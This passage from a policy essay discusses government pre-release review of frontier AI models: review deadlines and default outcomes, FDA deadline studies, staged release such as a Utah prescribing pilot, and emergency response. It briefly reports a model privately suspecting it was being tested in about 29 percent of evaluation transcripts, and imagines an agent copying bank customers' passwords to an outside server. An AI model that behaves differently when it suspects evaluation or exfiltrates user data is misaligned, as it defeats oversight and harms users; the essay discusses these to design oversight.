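Critics of compulsory approval can cite all these limits, and the lack of settled science that Nguyen and colleagues described. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that testing before release can't be the main way to keep models under control. It notes that Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29 percent of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavior tests, and did so most often in the scenarios most relevant to loss of control. The institute would put more weight on staged release, monitoring in use and repeated authorization.

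Official approval could also do harm if people trusted it too much. A hospital might skip its own checks because the regulator had cleared the underlying model, and a developer might cite the approval in court after an accident. On this view, having no certificate would be better than having one that overstates what the tests can prove.

The main reply is that without a regulator, the developer still has to decide whether to release the model, using the same imperfect results and with money at stake. OpenAI's leadership, for instance, decided that Astra's safeguards were sufficient. Weak measurement is therefore a poor reason to leave the decision to the company, though it does mean that an approval shouldn't be treated as proof of safety.

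Tests can already show that a model has a dangerous ability or that its safeguards fail, and a regulator can reasonably delay a release on that basis. They are much worse at showing that a model will behave well in situations nobody has tried. An approval should therefore state which version the testers examined, for what uses, with what access and for how long. If the approval showed that nobody had tested the model on medical records, a hospital would know it still had to check the model's discharge letters itself.

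## How fast a review must be, and what happens if it is late

Even an approval with accurately stated limits is of little use if it comes long after people needed the model. A review clock is the legal time limit for a regulator's review, and the default outcome is what happens by law if the regulator doesn't decide in time. The default can matter more than the length of the clock, because it determines who gains from a delay.

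### Possible default outcomes

A late FDA review has opposite effects at two stages of a drug's development. A company that wants to start testing a new drug on people may begin 30 days after sending the agency its plan, unless the agency orders a hold. But when the company applies to sell the drug, it must wait for a decision, even if the deadline has passed. This makes sense because an early trial usually involves a few dozen closely watched volunteers, while a drug on sale can reach millions of patients.

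| Default outcome | Who gains if the review is late | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Release allowed | The developer | A dangerous model goes on sale because the testers were busy |
| Release barred | Anyone who wants the model blocked | The regulator can block a safe model by doing nothing |
| Limited release | The developer, but only slightly | A few users can still misuse or leak the model |
| One extension, with published reasons | The regulator, briefly | The law still needs a default for when the extension ends |

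Under OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal law, the most capable models would need an evaluation by CAISI, the American testing center, before public release. If the center missed its deadline because of "bandwidth, hardware, personnel, or other constraints", the developer could deploy without penalty. Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology objected that developers would face the least scrutiny when the center was most overloaded. She suggested either funding the center to match its workload or replacing the automatic permission with a time-limited extension.

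The objection is sound. On the earlier illustrative figures, a regulator with three test teams would need more than three on 14 percent of days, or 26 percent if models arrived in pairs. Untested releases would therefore be most common when several companies launched at once. A developer could also answer the testers' questions slowly until the deadline passed. Delays may also come from the testers themselves. A 30-day clock could easily have run out while AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests in summer 2026.

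A shortage of government staff does not make an untested model any safer. OpenAI's rule does, however, protect developers from a hostile or underfunded regulator. The blueprint would also make evaluations compulsory only once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity. Khan accepts that avoiding a single government censor between a company and its release is a legitimate aim.

A better law would give the regulator one extension of perhaps 15 days, and only if it published its reasons, a list of unfinished tests and a new date. Pink Sheet's *Avoiding Drug Review Limbo* reports a similar proposal from drug industry executives, who advise the FDA to announce a new target date whenever it misses one. If the AI regulator also missed its second date, the developer of a closed model could release it to a limited group of customers.

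If a review is late, the developer of an open-weight model would still have to wait, because it cannot limit or reverse the release. It could ask a court to order the regulator to decide, as companies can already do when an American agency delays unreasonably. A model that has failed a test should stay off the market even after the deadline passes.

The law must also set when the clock starts. The FDA first checks that an application is complete, and a major change to the application can add three months. An AI review clock should start when the testers have working access to the model and its records, and it should pause if the developer withholds something they need. If the developer changes the model during the review, the regulator should get enough extra time to repeat the affected tests.

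### What fits into 30 days

Most American proposals set a 30-day period, but they end it at different events. President Trump's executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), describes voluntary access for up to 30 days before a developer releases a model to "other trusted partners". Developers and the government would choose these partners together, partly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The public might get the model weeks after these partners do. In Demis Hassabis's plan, the 30 days would end when a company made its model broadly available, according to SiliconANGLE.

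In both schemes, 30 days is a maximum, so a developer that submitted its model two days before release would still comply. The executive order doesn't need a default outcome for late reviews because the developer can release the model anyway. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) contrasts Hassabis's plan, which would start as voluntary, with that of Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who wants a federal agency that can block releases from its first day. Under Amodei's plan, the default outcome would matter immediately.

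The number seems to be a political compromise. A May draft of the order allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials pushed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The San Mateo Daily Journal reported that others in the industry had expected more than 30 days.

Governments rarely publish how long their tests take. The best-documented case is AISI's work on OpenAI's safeguards, which lasted from May to August 2025. Each round of attack and repair took about a week, so a 30-day review would have allowed about four rounds. The dispute over Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 took only 19 days to settle, but the government already knew which weakness it wanted the company to fix.

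Thirty days is usually long enough for tests that a computer can run and score. Testers can give a model hundreds of hacking puzzles and biology questions, have it try to break into a simulated network many times in parallel, and spend the remaining time looking for jailbreaks. They can also replay thousands of past tasks to study its behavior, as OpenAI did with Astra.

Thirty days is too short for a laboratory trial with amateurs, which can take months. Testers also cannot learn in that time whether doctors will stop checking a tool's letters after six months of good results. A regulator should therefore publish a list of the tests it can complete in 30 days and address the other questions by limiting the release.

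More time does not resolve every question either. METR had unusually deep access to Anthropic when it studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Even so, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations remained significantly uncertain. Another month might only have produced more evidence of the same kind.

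### What drug deadlines did to the FDA

The best evidence on how deadlines affect a regulator's decisions comes from the FDA. Since drugmakers began paying fees in 1992, the agency has had time goals for reviews. By 2008 it was promising to decide on 90 percent of new drugs within ten months, or within six for priority drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. No law required it to meet these goals, but it could lose fee income if it missed them. Average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

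A 2008 study by Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn in the *New England Journal of Medicine* compared drugs the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with those it approved at other times. Drugs approved just before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label. Safety withdrawals are rare, so the estimate of 5.5 was very imprecise, and the data were consistent with anything from 1.3 to 27.8.

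FDA officials disputed the results. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2011) then covered a longer period, with 1,034 drugs that the FDA had approved between 1950 and 2008. Under the six-month deadline, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to win approval in the sixth month as in the fourth. The approval rate then fell nearly twelvefold by the eighth month. No such peak appeared before the deadlines existed, and when the deadline for ordinary drugs moved from twelve months to ten, the peak moved too. This is strong evidence that the deadlines affected when the FDA decided.

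The evidence about safety is weaker. Among drugs the FDA approved from 1993 to 2007, those approved just before the deadline had 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal and 3.3 times the odds of a new black-box warning. Carpenter and colleagues also studied the FDA's meetings with outside experts, and suggested that reviewers had rushed the last steps, such as writing label warnings and planning how to manage a drug's risks.

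Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, replied that the analysis left out obvious confounding factors and used data with clear errors. After correcting the data and adding other factors, they found that the link between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was one of the FDA officials who had criticized the 2008 study, so the critics were not neutral, but their objections should still be answered on the merits. One possible confounding factor is that reviewers may approve simple drugs early, which would leave riskier drugs near the deadline even if the deadline itself had no effect on safety. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a 2026 review of the research, describes the link only as potential.

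Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021) studied informal deadlines in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*. They found that about 20 percent of approvals came in a surge before the December holidays, and that these drugs were associated with more adverse effects. Studying informal deadlines partly avoids the problem of difficult drugs, because a drug's risk is unlikely to depend on the time of year. In a Cato Institute brief of the same title, they proposed either spreading approvals more evenly or giving some drugs approved in busy periods a second review before the final go-ahead.

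Together, the studies show that regulators hurry before deadlines, and they give some reason to fear that hurried decisions are worse. They do not show that deadlines do more harm than good. Carpenter said in Occupational Health & Safety's *FDA Deadlines May Compromise Drug Safety by Rushing Approval* (2008) that his team was not arguing for abandoning deadlines. Faster reviews also benefited patients who got a good drug a year earlier.

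Hurrying could do more harm at an AI regulator than at the FDA. The FDA mostly reviews trials that a company has already finished, while an AI regulator has to produce much of its own evidence, so a short review also means fewer tests. But a developer can correct a closed model for every customer within hours, which makes some mistakes less harmful than they are with drugs.

The regulator can avoid rushing the final steps by ending its planned tests on day 20 and keeping the last ten days for repeat tests, discussion and writing the conditions of approval. It should record how many days were left when it made each decision. Another team could then recheck a sample of the approvals made in the last three days, before any of those models went into wider use.

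### How much AI improves during a review

Kinniment and colleagues at METR estimated in November 2026 that the length of task AI models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. They measure length by the time a skilled person would need, and count a task length as within reach if a model succeeds half the time. If the trend held for *t* months, the length would grow by a factor of:

growth = 2^(t ÷ 3.6)

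A 30-day review lasts about 0.99 months, so the formula gives growth of 21 percent (a factor of 1.21). METR put the best public models at up to 27 hours on its newer, harder tasks, and the table applies the formula to that figure.

| Delay | Growth factor | Task length at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 27 hours |
| 30 days | 1.21 | 33 hours |
| Ten months, as for an ordinary drug | 6.9 | 185 hours |
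| 18 months | 32 | 864 hours |

The model under review stays the same while its competitors improve. After 30 days, a model that started level with the best would be about 17 percent behind on this measure, a real but modest disadvantage for its developer. After a ten-month review, the model would be obsolete before it went on sale, and the regulator would have spent those months studying a level of danger that newer models had already exceeded. A deadline taken from ordinary drug reviews would therefore suit AI poorly.

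The table's last row shows the effect of the 18-month wait that Hashim and colleagues criticize in the draft SAFE AI Act. If the METR trend holds, models would by then handle tasks that take a person more than 21 working weeks. Halving that wait would do far more to keep the law relevant than cutting a review from 30 days to 15.

The calculation is only an illustration. METR's tasks are largely about software, and the trend could speed up or slow down. A model that can work for twice as long isn't necessarily twice as dangerous, since its safeguards may have improved too.

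### Saving time without dropping the test

Much of a review can happen before the time limit starts to run. Suppose it takes six days to set up access, eight to adapt the testing software, twelve to run the tests and ten to check the results and decide. That is 36 days, too long for a 30-day limit. If the developer gives notice a month before it submits the model, the testers can finish the first two steps before the 30 days begin. The remaining work takes 22 days, which leaves eight for testing a repaired safeguard.

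Early contact with the regulator seems to have worked for drugs. The FDA's Breakthrough Therapy program gives the makers of promising drugs earlier and more frequent advice. ITIF's *Streamlining Drug Approvals Without Compromising Safety* (2025) discusses research which found that the program shortened late-stage development by almost a quarter. The researchers found no sign that the drugs were less safe. The companies saved this time before they applied for approval, so the reviewers did not have to rush.

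Testers can also start before training ends, on a nearly finished version of the model. They might spend three weeks looking for its weak points, then need only a few days to check whether the final version has the same ones. But the regulator shouldn't approve the final version on the earlier results alone, because the last stages of training can change what a model can do and what it refuses to do.

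Shared tools save time for regulators and developers. If regulators in Britain and the EU use the same software, a developer has to connect its model only once, and each regulator can use tests the other has improved. The main risk is that they will all miss the same fault, so each should keep some tests of its own.

For an update, a short retest is often enough. OpenAI's blueprint calls for clear thresholds to determine when a new version needs another evaluation. If it does, the regulator could repeat every test the earlier version came close to failing, every test the change might affect, and a random tenth of the rest. This might take three to five days. The random tests matter because a developer that knew which tests to expect could neglect everything else.

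### Staged release and the Utah pilot

In a staged release, the developer widens a deployment in steps, and each step depends on evidence from the one before. This lets people start using a model before the regulator has answered every question. In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health can prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026).

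For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves every prescription before it takes effect. From then until the 500th patient, a doctor reviews the decisions afterwards. After that, a doctor checks only a weekly sample. If the doctors find no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 3 percent after 100 patients and 0.6 percent after 500. A rate of 0.6 percent may be tolerable for an acne cream but would be far too high for a drug that can stop someone's heart.

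The weekly sample can detect a problem that appears later, though slowly. If 1 percent of prescriptions contain a serious error and a doctor checks 20 a week, the doctor has an 18 percent chance of seeing at least one error in any given week and a 93 percent chance over 13 weeks. Doubling the sample to 40 would give almost the same chance in half the time, so the regulator should enlarge the sample after each update to the system.

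The regulator should consider a system's errors as well as its number of patients before loosening supervision. A system could reach its 100th patient after doctors had rejected 15 of its prescriptions. The regulator should set a maximum number of errors for each stage in advance, and send a system back a stage if the system exceeds that number.

A frontier model could go first to a few security teams, then to business customers whose identity the developer has checked, and finally to the public. The executive order's trusted partners would form the first stage. Staged release works only if early mistakes are small, visible and reversible. If a model might help someone make a biological weapon, releasing it to even one customer could be too dangerous, so its safeguards have to pass testing before the first stage. Publishing a model's weights should always come last, because no further stages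 are possible afterwards.

### Monitoring and emergency call-outs

A model can become more dangerous after its approval even if nobody changes it. Attackers share new jailbreaks, and outside programmers build tools that help the model work for longer. The regulator should therefore retest widely used frontier models every few months with the latest attacks. It should also receive incident reports and statistics on how often the safeguards block requests. Under Hassabis's plan, developers would work with the standards body to fix critical weaknesses found after release, SiliconANGLE reported.

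OpenAI's blueprint acknowledges that tests tied to deployments may not show governments how AI abilities are developing, and adds periodic assessments by outside organizations. But its incident reporting has a gap for open-weight models, which Khan points out run on other people's computers, where the developer cannot observe incidents. The regulator would have to collect reports on these models from hospitals, security firms and the companies that rent out computing power.

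Some incidents cannot wait for a scheduled retest. Suppose a bank notices on a Saturday afternoon that an AI agent is copying customers' passwords to an outside server. The bank calls the regulator's emergency number, and the on-call team leader calls back within the hour. The leader orders the developer to keep all its logs and an exact copy of the model, and to cut off the agent's internet access. Customers can still use the agent to summarize documents.

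The team reaches the developer's office on Sunday. By Tuesday it has reproduced the fault in 4 of 200 attempts and traced it to an update from the week before. The developer restores the previous version, which the team tests 3,000 times without a failure, so the true failure rate is probably below 0.1 percent. The regulator lets 5 percent of customers reconnect their agents to the internet on Friday, and the rest a week later.

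In an emergency, the regulator should order a halt by default, because it has to act before it knows the cause. That first order should lapse after a short period, perhaps seven days, unless the regulator renews it with evidence. Otherwise, a false alarm could keep a useful product off the market for months. The regulator should also publish an account of each call-out, including those that proved unnecessary.

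### The costs of delay and of harm

Users lose most from a delay when they have no good alternative. *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It* argues that slow drug approvals cause avoidable deaths. Its evidence includes a 1973 study by the economist Sam Peltzman, who found that a 1962 law requiring drugmakers to prove that their products worked had greatly slowed the arrival of new drugs without measurably improving safety. Drug trials normally accept a 2.5 percent chance of approving a drug that doesn't work, but according to a calculation the article cites, the best figure for pancreatic cancer patients would be between 23.9 and 27.8 percent, because they have so little to lose.

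This is a good argument for faster review when the person who benefits from a product also bears most of its risk. A cancer patient can weigh the danger and agree to it, but people whose hospital loses power in a cyberattack did not agree to that risk, and may never have used the model the attacker used. Risks imposed on people without their agreement justify a stricter test, even if many users would rather skip it.

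Developers lose revenue during a review, but uncertainty can cost them more than a fixed wait. A 30-day deadline lets a company plan its launch, which it can't do if officials may intervene without warning. After the government's moves against Anthropic's models and OpenAI's Sol model in summer 2026, both companies called its demands excessive for the safety problems officials had identified, according to Claims Journal. Technology leaders also complained that the government acted case by case.

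Developers also worry about foreign competitors. When the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model that July, the investor David Sacks called it "concerning" and blamed America for "tying itself in knots", partly by seeking government approval of models. If every company that sells in a country faces the same review period, none gains an advantage there. But the review would not delay a foreign open-weight model that anyone can download, so the complaint is partly justified, though it is a better reason to keep the review short than to drop it.

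The trade-off depends on how many dangerous faults each extra month of testing finds. Suppose a month's delay costs users and the developer £200 million, and an untested model has a 1 percent chance of causing £50 billion in damage, an expected loss of £500 million. If the first month of testing would catch half of the dangerous faults, it is worth the delay because it prevents £250 million of expected damage. A second month that would catch only another tenth of them is not worthwhile, since it would prevent £50 million of expected damage and cost another £200 million.

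Now suppose the regulator finds a specific warning sign in the first month, such as a safeguard that fails for reasons nobody can explain, and the chance of disaster rises to 10 percent. The second month would then prevent £500 million of expected damage, more than twice its cost. The numbers are invented, but they show why a regulator should have to name the problem it is investigating before it gets an extension.
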